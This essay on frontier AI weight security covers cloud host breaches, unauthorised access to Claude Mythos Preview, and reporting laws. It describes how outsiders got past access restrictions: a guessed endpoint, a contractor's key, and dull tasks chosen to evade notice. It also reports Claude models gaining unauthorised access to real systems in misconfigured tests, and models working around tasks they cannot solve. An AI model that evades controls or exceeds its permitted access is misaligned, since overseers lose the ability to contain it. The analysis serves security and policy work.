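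Hugging Face's monitoring did better than Microsoft's had in 2023. The company detected the intrusion itself, and investigators could reconstruct it from more than 17,000 recorded events. Dubach puts the activity inside its systems at about two and a half days. That would have been long enough to take a 2-terabyte model at 100 megabits a second. Hugging Face also can't rely on tight limits on outgoing data, because its business is sending large model files to strangers, so a private model stored there loses much of the protection its size would otherwise give it.

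The same intruder got into accounts at other services. Fortune (2026) confirmed that Modal Labs, which rents out computing power, was among the companies affected. OpenAI counted four accounts on four services, opened with publicly exposed login details, and saw no evidence of wider damage to those providers. A break-in at one customer's account exposes that customer, but OpenAI said the intruder had compromised Hugging Face's platform itself, which puts other customers at risk as well.

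### More guards, more customers behind one flaw

The usual argument for large hosts is that they employ far more security staff than any AI developer could. This is true of Microsoft. A February press release (Microsoft, 2026) describes a security team equivalent to 35,000 engineers, probably more people than Anthropic and OpenAI employ together. A young company that built its own data centre would have to recruit guards, network specialists and people who understand signing keys, and would probably make mistakes that Amazon or Microsoft corrected long ago.

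The size of Microsoft's security staff is a poor guide to how well they protect any particular system. Microsoft was already one of the largest security employers in the world in 2023, yet it learned of the breach from a customer. Its engineers have to protect more than a billion customers and some products designed over 20 years ago, and the 2016 key stayed active because nobody had made removing it a priority.

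The argument against large hosts is that one flaw can affect many customers at once. To use invented numbers, suppose ten developers each run their own data centre, with an independent 5 per cent yearly chance of losing their weights through it. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is about 40 per cent. If all ten move to one host with a 1 per cent yearly chance of a breach that exposes everybody, the chance that anyone loses weights through the data centre falls to 1 per cent, but all ten may lose them together.

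The number of other customers who would suffer in the same breach does not affect a single developer's claim, because that developer's own risk has still fallen from 5 per cent to 1. Governments have more reason to care, since a foreign state would gain more from taking ten leading models in one operation than from a single theft, and ten developers would have to respond at once. Even so, if one leaked model is enough to cause a catastrophe, the shared host is safer on these figures.

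The figures hold only if attackers try equally hard in both cases, which is unlikely. A key to ten developers' storage is worth far more than a key to one, so a state would put more effort into getting it. If the extra effort raised the host's risk from 1 per cent to 5, each developer would be no safer than in its own building. A developer that keeps full copies with three hosts also faces the three risks added together. Moving to a host does not protect the developer's own staff accounts, which a thief can attack wherever the machines are.

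Large hosts probably still have the better case for security against ordinary criminals, who would struggle to steal a well-kept signing key. Their case is much weaker against states, because a state-linked group caused the best-documented failure of a large host's identity system. Differences in hosts' practices may matter more than their size. A developer comparing hosts would want to know how many customers a single key can sign for, how soon the host replaces its keys, and whether it can detect a token it did not issue. The board recommended that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, check every year which of these practices each major host follows and publish the results, naming any company that refused to answer. A developer could cite such results in its assurance case, where a count of the host's engineers would be of little use.

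## Claude Mythos Preview in 2026: access through contractors and testers

A developer can lose control of who uses a model even when its weights are safe at every host. This happened to Anthropic in April 2026, when people it had not authorised gained access to Claude Mythos Preview through its contractors. Anthropic had kept the model from general release because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. It gave selected organisations access under a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Built In's *What Is Claude Mythos and Why Is Anthropic Restricting Access?* names Apple and Microsoft among these organisations.

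### Two accounts of one month

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) broke the story on 21 April. An unnamed person told Bloomberg that a handful of users in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, and had used it regularly since. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the claim.

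Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* carries a longer extract from Bloomberg's story, which explains the method. The users belonged to a channel on the chat service Discord whose members hunt for information about unreleased models. A recent data breach at Mercor, a start-up that works with several leading AI developers, had revealed the format Anthropic used for its models' online locations. The group used that format to guess where Mythos was. One member also had permission to use Anthropic's models through contract work evaluating them for another company. The group said that, to avoid Anthropic's notice, it stuck to tasks such as building simple websites, and that it could reach other unreleased Anthropic models.

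Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating possible access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence that the activity went further.

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic described an incident that sounds similar but began differently. According to The Next Web, someone outside the company tipped off Anthropic in April, and Anthropic found that a small number of contract workers at data-labelling vendors had obtained an API key through a software flaw and used models outside their assigned work. These vendors hire people to write and rate text for training, and an API key is a secret string that a program sends to identify its account. According to the security blogger's commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the flaw was in a data collection platform, and the key worked through the vendor environment, not Anthropic's production interface.

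| | Bloomberg's source | Anthropic's Risk Report |
|---|---|---|
| Who got in | A handful of forum members, at least one of them a contractor | A few contractors at data-labelling vendors |
| How | One member's contractor access, plus a guess at the model's location | A software flaw that gave them an API key |
| For how long | From announcement day until at least Bloomberg's report | Several weeks in all, about two of them with Mythos Preview in reach |
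| How it ended | The group still had access when Bloomberg reported | Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day |

The two accounts probably describe one incident, since the month, model and vendor connection match, but Anthropic does not appear to have confirmed this. The details can be reconciled. The group may have guessed where to find the model and used the key to get in. If Bloomberg's questions tipped off Anthropic, the company could have cut off access soon after the live demonstration. But if there were two incidents, two separate groups got into the restricted model within weeks of its announcement.

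The remedy depends on how the contractors got access. If a contractor used an ordinary permission to open a model that the job did not require, Anthropic had set its permissions too broadly. The permissions may have been fine if contractors instead exploited a flaw in the vendor's software.

Anthropic responded quickly, taking ninety minutes from when it learned of the problem, but Mythos Preview had already been within reach for about two weeks. Noticing the problem in half the time would have shortened the exposure by about a week, compared with 45 minutes for halving the response time. Someone outside Anthropic alerted the company, as happened with the 2023 intrusion at Microsoft.

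### A stolen key and a stolen file

In both accounts, the users sent prompts and received answers. According to The Next Web, nobody took weights, reached customers' data or breached Anthropic's core networks. The incident therefore did not disprove Anthropic's weight-security claim, though it would have disproved a claim that only approved organisations could use Mythos Preview.

| | Stolen access | Stolen weights |
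|---|---|---|
| Can the developer end it? | Yes, by cancelling the key | No |
| Can the developer see what the thief does? | Yes, if it logs that route | No |
| Which safeguards remain? | The model's safety training, plus any filters running on that route | The safety training, until the thief removes it |
| How far can it spread? | To anyone with the key, until the developer cancels it | To anyone, for good |

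The first row is the biggest advantage, and it also works on a large scale. After a US export order shut down other versions of Mythos in June 2026, some early testers, including the security company Dragos and the network company Cisco, kept their access to the preview, but ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost its access (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*). An order like this could not have shut down copies of the weights that were already on strangers' computers.

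A hostile user could have spent two weeks using Mythos to collect unpatched flaws in other people's software, and the list would have stayed useful after the key was cancelled. The model had found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and Mozilla had used it to find and patch 271 flaws in Firefox. The Discord group said it had run no cybersecurity prompts, which was fortunate and had little to do with Anthropic's controls.

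According to thezvi, Anthropic reviewed the logs afterward and judged the risk low. But the logs did not reveal the intrusion while it was going on. If the Discord group is the one described in the Risk Report, its choice of dull tasks may partly explain why.

The contractors' access had fewer safeguards than an ordinary customer's would have had, because Mythos Preview ran on this route without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. This made the access less different from theft of the weights than usual, but the contractors still could not retrain the model to remove its refusals, as a thief could.

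Someone with access to a model can also end up with something like their own copy through distillation, which means training an imitation on the model's answers. Thezvi would worry about this most in the April incident. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and the imitation gets noticeably better at high-risk tasks such as hacking. Collecting 10,000 transcripts in two weeks takes one every two minutes, which a simple script would manage but people building websites by hand would not. The imitation would probably be weaker than the original, but Anthropic could never revoke its weights. Anthropic should have seen traffic on that scale when it reviewed the logs, and there is no public sign that it did.

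### "It was bound to happen"

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* that about 40 companies had authorised access when the story broke. David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software security company Contrast Security, told him that thousands of people at those companies probably had access. Lindner said that "it was bound to happen" and that each addition to the group made it more likely.

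Anthropic expanded the programme, according to Built In, which gives no numbers. The only figures come from a weak source, an access guide by the blogger baeseokjae, who says the programme began with roughly 50 partners and later added about 150 more, in over 15 countries.

Whether a leak was bound to happen depends on how reliable each person is. If 40 organisations each let 50 people use the model, 2,000 people have access. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one does so is 86 per cent, and Lindner is right. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance, it is 18 per cent, rising to 63 per cent with 200 organisations. The same arithmetic applies to LLaMA, but leaked access is less serious than leaked weights because the developer can end it once it finds out.

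Lindner also concluded that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. This doesn't follow, because the forum had a member with a contractor's permission, which most outsiders lack. The worry is reasonable, since a foreign intelligence service could recruit such a person, but nobody has published evidence that one did.

In both accounts, people got around the restriction through a contractor's work for Anthropic, and neither account blames an employee of the approved companies. Anyone who had assessed the restriction by counting Glasswing partners would have missed these people.

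### Fifty thousand workers and their employers' checks

Developers pay large numbers of workers to talk to a model and rate its answers, and use the ratings in training. According to the same Risk Report, roughly 50,000 people did this for Anthropic from May 2025 to April 2026 on platforms where the biological classifiers were not running. They generated about 133 million exchanges. The great majority could hold open-ended conversations with the model rather than choosing between fixed answers.

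The cause was a setting meant for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so nobody could find suspicious conversations later without going back to the raw transcripts.

Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted these workers. Anthropic wrote that many of the vendors had no screening "capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", apparently the less demanding of its two categories for chemical and biological weapons. In a footnote, it conceded that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, for example in red-teaming, where workers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

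This delegated claim has almost no support. Even if only one worker in 10,000 had bad intentions, a workforce of 50,000 would include about five such workers. Anthropic left the claim out of its February report, which it later admitted "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It has since revised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low.

Once it knew, Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the workers had typed:

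- Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.
- Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them.
- Of the remaining 440, all but 62 came from deliberate red-teaming.
- Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

The search is reassuring about ordinary workers but much less so about red-teamers. Staff read 30 of about 378 red-teaming transcripts. If 35 of the 378 had been real attempts to get weapons advice, a random sample of 30 would have had about a 5 per cent chance of including none of them. Even reading all 378 might not have shown whether any attempts were real, because a red-teamer's job is to ask for dangerous material, and a terrorist in that job would type much the same things.

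Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and it believes building a weapon takes sustained help over weeks. Thezvi is not convinced that short conversations are harmless, because someone stuck on a single step may need only one good answer. Both are more worried that similar gaps may exist. Anthropic wrote that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

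Better vetting would help, but no vendor can reliably screen tens of thousands of temporary workers for terrorist intentions. It is easier to reduce the number of workers who need careful vetting. Most people who rate answers don't need the filters off. If a developer leaves them on for everyone except a few hundred red-teamers, it only has to vet that group properly, and it can do that itself.

### What Anthropic asks of outside testers

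Outside evaluators also work with less protected models, because filters would hide what a model can do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed in July 2026 that misconfigured test environments at one partner, the security company Irregular, had led to Claude models gaining unauthorised access to real computer systems.

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and then asked every organisation that runs them with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, lists them:

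- **Isolation.** By default, tests run in a hardened sandbox, meaning a sealed-off computing environment, with no internet access. Its only outside connection is to the model's interface, and the API keys stay outside the sandbox. Partners verify the set-up before every evaluation.
- **Trying to break out first.** The model examines the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then actually tries to escape, under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. Its instructions are to stop and report if it succeeds.
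- **Solvable tasks.** Partners confirm that each challenge has a solution, since a model that cannot complete a task tends to look for a way around it.
- **Explicit limits.** Every prompt states which targets, actions and networks the model may use. Partners phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as facts, which may turn out to be false.
- **Live monitoring.** An automated monitor that knows the limits follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model breaks a limit, the monitor ends the exercise and alerts a person.

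When a test needs internet access, Anthropic works out with the partner whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes out of bounds. Outside tests have resumed on these terms, and Anthropic follows the same practices itself.

Anthropic's wording has since become firmer. In August it "asked" partners to commit to best practices. In a later assessment of the incidents, it refers back to the August list but calls the practices requirements that partners "must meet" before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Anthropic also promised companion practices for organisations that use Claude Mythos 5, a successor to the preview that also runs without those safeguards.

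These are sensible rules for containing a model, though they do much less to control the people who use it. Keeping keys out of the sandbox stops the model from taking one, but the list doesn't cover how a partner vets its staff, whether each tester has a separate key or how soon a key expires. A partner could follow every rule and still have a contractor like those in the April incident. The list also leaves most of the checking to the partners, although Anthropic had promised in July to do "more rigorous assurance work with the vendors we rely on".

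Anthropic was spending heavily on security at the time. In early April it began a company-wide effort that temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The effort also cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights. Anthropic later wrote, "What this work missed was evaluations—and third-party evaluations above all."

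### What it costs to keep testers out

Outside testers find problems that developers miss or would prefer not to report. Giving fewer people access, the obvious response to these incidents, could mean that fewer of those problems are found or reported.

Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, unpublished material for a review of the February Risk Report's section on automated research. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own models and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. According to thezvi, Anthropic already knew of weaknesses more severe than any of these.

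The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had a similar role. In 2025 it worked with models at several stages of development and with early versions of the safeguards, and Anthropic changed its defences in response. Thezvi reads the August Risk Report as showing that AISI is much better at finding new ways past Claude's safeguards than Anthropic's other methods are. But eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that AISI did not get to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, and that only selected American organisations can use the model. AISI can still find problems after release, but too late for Anthropic to fix them before anyone is exposed.

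Excluding a tester like AISI removes very little risk. AISI is one organisation with trained staff, while the vendors had tens of thousands of workers whom Anthropic had not vetted. A developer that wants fewer people to have access to an unfiltered model should start by excluding those who don't need it for their work.

Restriction also hurts defenders, because companies outside the programme can't use the model to find their own flaws. Lindner expects small companies to struggle most with AI-assisted attacks. The benefit of restriction shrinks as other developers catch up. The security blogger who read the August report thinks GLM 5.3, a freely available model, is already as capable as the restricted Mythos 5. If that is right, the restriction now mostly inconveniences people who follow the rules. It still made sense in April if it gave Mozilla and others a few months' head start.

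### Studying the weights without taking them away

LLaMA's recipients got a complete copy of the weights for research that needed more than prompts and answers. A developer can instead keep the weights and let researchers work with them on systems it controls.

One way to give researchers access is a secure room at the developer's premises, or at a site both sides trust, where they work on a machine with no outside connection. Researchers leave their phones and drives at the door, and someone checks any results before they leave the room. This allows almost any experiment, but it is slow and expensive, and each researcher becomes one more person who could smuggle out a drive.

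The other is remote access to more than the model's answers. The researcher sends an experiment to the developer's servers, which run it and return the result. To study retraining, for example, a researcher would submit the training examples, the server would retrain a temporary copy of the model, and the researcher would question that copy. The weights never leave the developer's servers, though the developer has to remember to delete the temporary copy.

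Developers who grant remote access need to be careful about what it returns. In a hypothetical model with 100 layers, each producing 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, the full internal record of one token is 2 megabytes, which would take five hours to send under RAND's cap of 400 kilobytes an hour. Such records could also reveal the weights. A basic step in a model multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights. Anyone who sees the inputs and outputs of one such step for 10,000 sufficiently different tokens has, in principle, enough equations to solve for the whole table.

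It is therefore safer to run the analysis where the weights are stored and send back only a summary, such as a score or a chart. A summary is enough for a researcher who wants to know whether a model represents a lie differently from a mistake. It suits exploratory work less well, because people who don't yet know what they are looking for want to see everything.

Anthropic has chosen a third arrangement, which puts evaluators inside the company. Under an agreement to investigate the incidents at Irregular, METR can read transcripts from well beyond the period in question and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and Anthropic and METR can extend it. In October, Anthropic went further and began giving a METR team "employee-like access", according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR will publish its risk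 assessments.

A second evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies say that each expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. In its October update, Anthropic says that evaluators should neither hold equity in the company they evaluate nor depend on it financially or operationally. Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether evaluators are independent in this second sense until they know who pays them.

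Embedding evaluators avoids an extra copy of the weights but adds insiders. An evaluator with access to systems that process weights is a sophisticated insider under Anthropic's definition, and its security claim does not cover sophisticated insiders. Anthropic can avoid this by giving evaluators documents, transcripts and a way to run experiments, but not permission to read the weights file.

All these arrangements also reverse the usual problem of trust. When the developer runs the machine, the evaluator has to trust that it holds the real model, and that the developer will not study the tests and train the next model to pass them. Attestation could help with the first problem, because a signed hardware report can show that the machine loaded the same file that the developer serves to customers. The second problem is harder to solve technically, but an evaluator who works alongside the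 staff has a better chance of noticing it. A company can host only a few such teams, so for the thousands of academics who once applied for LLaMA, remote access is the only arrangement here that could realistically replace a download.

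## What European and American rules require for copies held by others

Contracts between developers and their hosts are mostly private, so outsiders can't check what a host has promised about the weights it stores. The main European and American rules on frontier models are the EU's code of practice and the state laws of California, New York and Illinois. All of them put the duty to protect weights on the developer, rather than on every organisation that holds a copy. They differ in how far that duty extends to copies on other organisations' machines, and in whether anyone has to report a theft.

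### The EU code and its registry of copies

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to protect those models with adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show that it complies in another way. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission is due to start enforcing them a year later.

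Signatories commit to protecting a model's weights from the start of development until they publish or securely delete them. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. More models become exempt as downloadable models improve, and OpenAI's o3, the model at Los Alamos, is probably exempt by now.

Each signatory has to set a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers it means to stop. The goal must cover at least:

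- outside attackers other than states, with roughly the ability of ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million, and who start with no access to the target
- insiders, meaning people or AI models "with access to sensitive organisational resources", such as senior managers, disgruntled employees and industrial spies who have infiltrated the company
- any other attackers the developer expects.

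The outside attackers resemble those that RAND's SL3 is meant to stop. The code does not name states as attackers, so a developer has to include them only if it expects a state to attack.

This definition of insiders depends on access, much like the one Holden Karnofsky defended in the dispute over Claude. A host's technician could fit it, although all the human examples are people inside the target organisation. A host's own espionage team is harder to classify because it arguably has access already, so it may not count as an outside attacker, and it hasn't infiltrated anyone. The developer can add such a team as an expected attacker, but the code doesn't clearly require the developer to do so.

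Anthropic has signed the code, but the security claim in its Risk Reports excludes sophisticated insiders. This exclusion doesn't prove a breach, because Anthropic uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet regulatory requirements. However, a Security Goal with the same exclusion would be hard to reconcile with a definition of insiders that includes senior managers.

The code covers places more clearly than people. Signatories must keep a secure internal registry of "all devices and locations" where they store weights, with no exception for rented machines or copies at a laboratory. A complete registry would also list the forgotten copies that RAND warned about. It is unclear what counts as a device in a cloud, where the host typically spreads and duplicates files across many disks and the customer sees only a storage area and a region. A developer might therefore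 satisfy the code without knowing which buildings hold its weights.

Signatories that rent their machines need the host's cooperation for several other measures. They restrict entry to data centres and inspect them regularly, set alerts for copying to unmanaged devices, and use confidential computing "as appropriate". They may substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives, but must justify this to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models.

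Signatories must also run background checks on employees and contractors who might get access to unreleased weights. A cloud company is a contractor in the ordinary sense, but the stated aim is to stop people who seek "work-related access with the Signatory", which suggests the rule is meant for the developer's own workforce. A technician hired by the host may therefore fall outside it.

Outside evaluators must have "appropriate internal and external information security protocols". Once a model is on the market, the developer can give them access through an interface, on its premises, on hardware it supplies or by publishing the weights. If the developer supplies hardware, a copy of the weights could end up in the evaluator's office. That copy would belong in the registry, but the code doesn't specify how the evaluator should guard it. Anthropic avoids this problem by running external evaluations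 through its interface.

The code calls for independent security reviews only where the developer's "internal expertise is inadequate", so a large developer could argue that it needs none. If a developer has commissioned such reviews, it gives the available reports to the AI Office, subject to confidentiality agreements.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft as signatories. They signed as providers of models, and each signatory's security commitment covers "their models". On the natural reading, Amazon has promised under the code to protect the weights of its own models but not those of Claude.

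### California's duty to describe

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, mainly requires developers to publish their safety practices and follow them. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they stop "internal or external parties" from altering or transferring "unreleased model weights" without authorisation.

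A host's employee is either an internal or an external party, so the developer can't exclude hosts by disputing who counts as an insider. The law also doesn't limit the duty to the developer's own machines. But it sets no minimum level of security, and a short, general description might be enough to comply.

The law does not define "unreleased". Unreleased weights could be those of a model that nobody outside the developer can use yet, or any weights the developer has not published. On the narrower reading, the duty would end when a model like Claude went on sale, even though its weights were still secret. The EU code also does not define the word, but its duty to protect weights clearly continues until they are published or deleted.

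The law constrains a developer more once it has described its practices. A large developer that breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about complying with it, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer could therefore be penalized for claiming to have inspected its hosts when it hadn't, though statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. The rule also gives developers a reason to be vague, since making fewer commitments about their hosts leaves them fewer to break.

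Theft of weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The developer must report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Read literally, the 24-hour rule does not cover a theft until someone has been hurt, because the theft is not a critical safety incident before then. A developer that knew a terrorist group had its weights could therefore have no duty to report the theft under either deadline.

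Even an injury might go unreported, because the developer may never learn that someone used a stolen copy to cause it. Nobody has publicly traced an injury to the LLaMA or Miqu leaks, so neither would have been reportable under this test, even if the law had existed and covered the models.

The same statute's whistleblower section uses a broader definition that also covers a theft causing damage to or loss of property. That definition helps determine which employees the law protects when they raise concerns, but not what the developer must report.

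The law may not always cover copies held by government, because it does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If OpenAI's agreement on Los Alamos forbids the company to disclose a breach of the classified network, the agreement would probably override the law. Agreements for pre-release access under the June 2026 order could do the same.

### New York and Illinois

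New York first passed a stricter rule. Its original bill, published by the New York State Senate, counted theft, accidental release or unauthorised access to weights as a safety incident if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if nobody had been injured. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments, which became law on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

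The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed the original text and replaced it with one much closer to California's. Unauthorised access to weights now has to be reported only if it results in harm. The *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, a copy of the Wikipedia article, specifies that harm as death or injury. The change removed the feature most useful for weight security, a report that arrives while authorities might still prevent harm.

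New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter reporting deadline than California's law. Developers must notify a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that an incident has happened or learning enough to reasonably believe it has, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final act does not require third-party audits (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). The department can add reporting requirements by regulation, so it might be able to restore some of what the amendment removed.

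Illinois's SB 315 closely follows the definitions in the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so a theft without injury is probably not reportable there either. Most of the law also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the law requires a report to a state agency and the attorney general within 72 hours, and to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

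Illinois also requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 1 January 2028. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, auditors examine the risks of models and the measures against them, and neither auditor nor developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer publishes a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the report and gives the full report to the agency and the attorney general on request.

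These audits could provide the evidence about hosts that outsiders now lack. But the developer is the one required to undergo an audit, so auditors will probably be able to inspect a host's machines only if the developer's contract with the host allows it. Developers that sign hosting contracts before 2028 without a right of inspection may have trouble adding one later.

### A host's employee copies the weights

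Suppose a large American developer stores an unreleased model with a cloud host, and one of the host's employees copies the weights to a drive. The host notices on 1 March 2027, investigates, and tells the developer on 11 March, by which time nobody has been hurt.

| Rule | Must the developer report this theft? | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Probably | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 5 days after becoming aware |
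| California | No, unless death or injury results | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| New York | Apparently not, unless death or injury results | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determination or reasonable belief |
| Illinois | Probably not, unless death or injury results | State agency and attorney general | 72 hours after reasonable belief |

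Under the EU code, the developer would have until 16 March, 15 days after the host found out, to report the incident. It would then have to update the report at least every four weeks until the incident was resolved, and submit a final version within 60 days of resolving it. An incident counts as resolved once the developer has taken corrective measures, including repairing the harm "if possible", so the developer could close the case while the thief still had the weights.

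The European duty to report stolen weights is only probable. The code's five-day deadline applies when the involvement of a developer's model "led to" a serious cybersecurity breach. The code counts access to weights by any unauthorised actor as a breach, which seems to include access by a human thief, but the model's involvement does not lead to the breach when the model is simply what was stolen. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which the code adopts, covers harm to people, infrastructure, fundamental rights, property and the environment, and does not mention stolen weights. It is also uncertain how far the duty applies to a model not yet on the European market, although the code covers development before release. A cautious developer would report anyway, since the code does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

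None of these rules requires the host to report. California's law requires a developer to report incidents involving "its frontier models", so even a host that builds its own frontier models does not have to report the theft of a customer's model. Members of the public may report critical safety incidents to California, and the host could do so if someone had been hurt. Other laws may still apply, such as the EU's NIS2 directive, a general cybersecurity law that requires many cloud companies to warn national authorities of significant incidents within 24 hours. The theft of a customer's secret files might qualify. The host's contract may also require it to tell the developer.

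The contract with the host matters most, because every deadline in the table starts only when the developer knows about the theft. If the host had stayed silent for six months, the developer would have broken no reporting rule. Anthropic requires vendors that host its data or infrastructure to have a documented security programme, independent audits and recognised certifications. The deadline for those vendors to report a theft is not public.

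### Should hosts have duties of their own?

The case for regulating hosts directly starts with this delay. The host controls the buildings and the lowest layers of software, and it may be the only organisation with evidence of what its employee did. It also has reasons to keep quiet, because it could lose customers and be sued if it admitted the theft. A developer that depends on a few large hosts for computing power may be unable to negotiate strict terms with them, but a legislature could impose those terms on every host.

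The Cyber Safety Review Board came close to this view when it recommended yearly public checks on the major hosts. The board was concerned with cloud services in general, but its reasoning also applies to weights, because customers can't inspect a host's identity system themselves.

The opposing view is that the developer should answer for every copy because it chose who holds them. If the law divided the duty, developer and host could each blame the other after a theft. A developer that is fully responsible has a strong reason to pick careful hosts, limit the number of copies and pay for inspections. California's legislature leaned toward this view when it declared that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", and New York adopted the same finding. Neither statement rules out duties for hosts. The EU code could hardly have included such duties, because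 it only describes how model providers can meet their own obligations under the Act.

Regulating hosts also creates practical problems. A host may not know which of its customers' files are weights, and a duty to find out would give it a reason to inspect them, which is what confidential computing is meant to prevent. Regulators would also have more companies to supervise. The experts who led the drafting of the code's security chapter already thought the AI Office's safety unit should grow to 100 staff, according to a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

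A narrow reporting duty would avoid most of these drawbacks. The developer could tell the host which storage areas and machines hold weights, without letting it read them. The host would have to notify the developer and a regulator within, say, 72 hours of suspecting unauthorised access to the weights. The developer would still be responsible for choosing the host and protecting the weights. In the example, the developer would have been notified by 4 March instead of 11 March. The same rule could apply to a laboratory or customer that accepts a copy, which would already know what it had received.

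None of this would help much unless the states also dropped the requirement that someone be hurt before a theft has to be reported. New York's original wording shows that a legislature can define a reportable theft by the risk it creates. Such a rule would produce more reports, some about thefts that turn out to be harmless, but few organisations hold frontier weights, so a regulator could probably cope.
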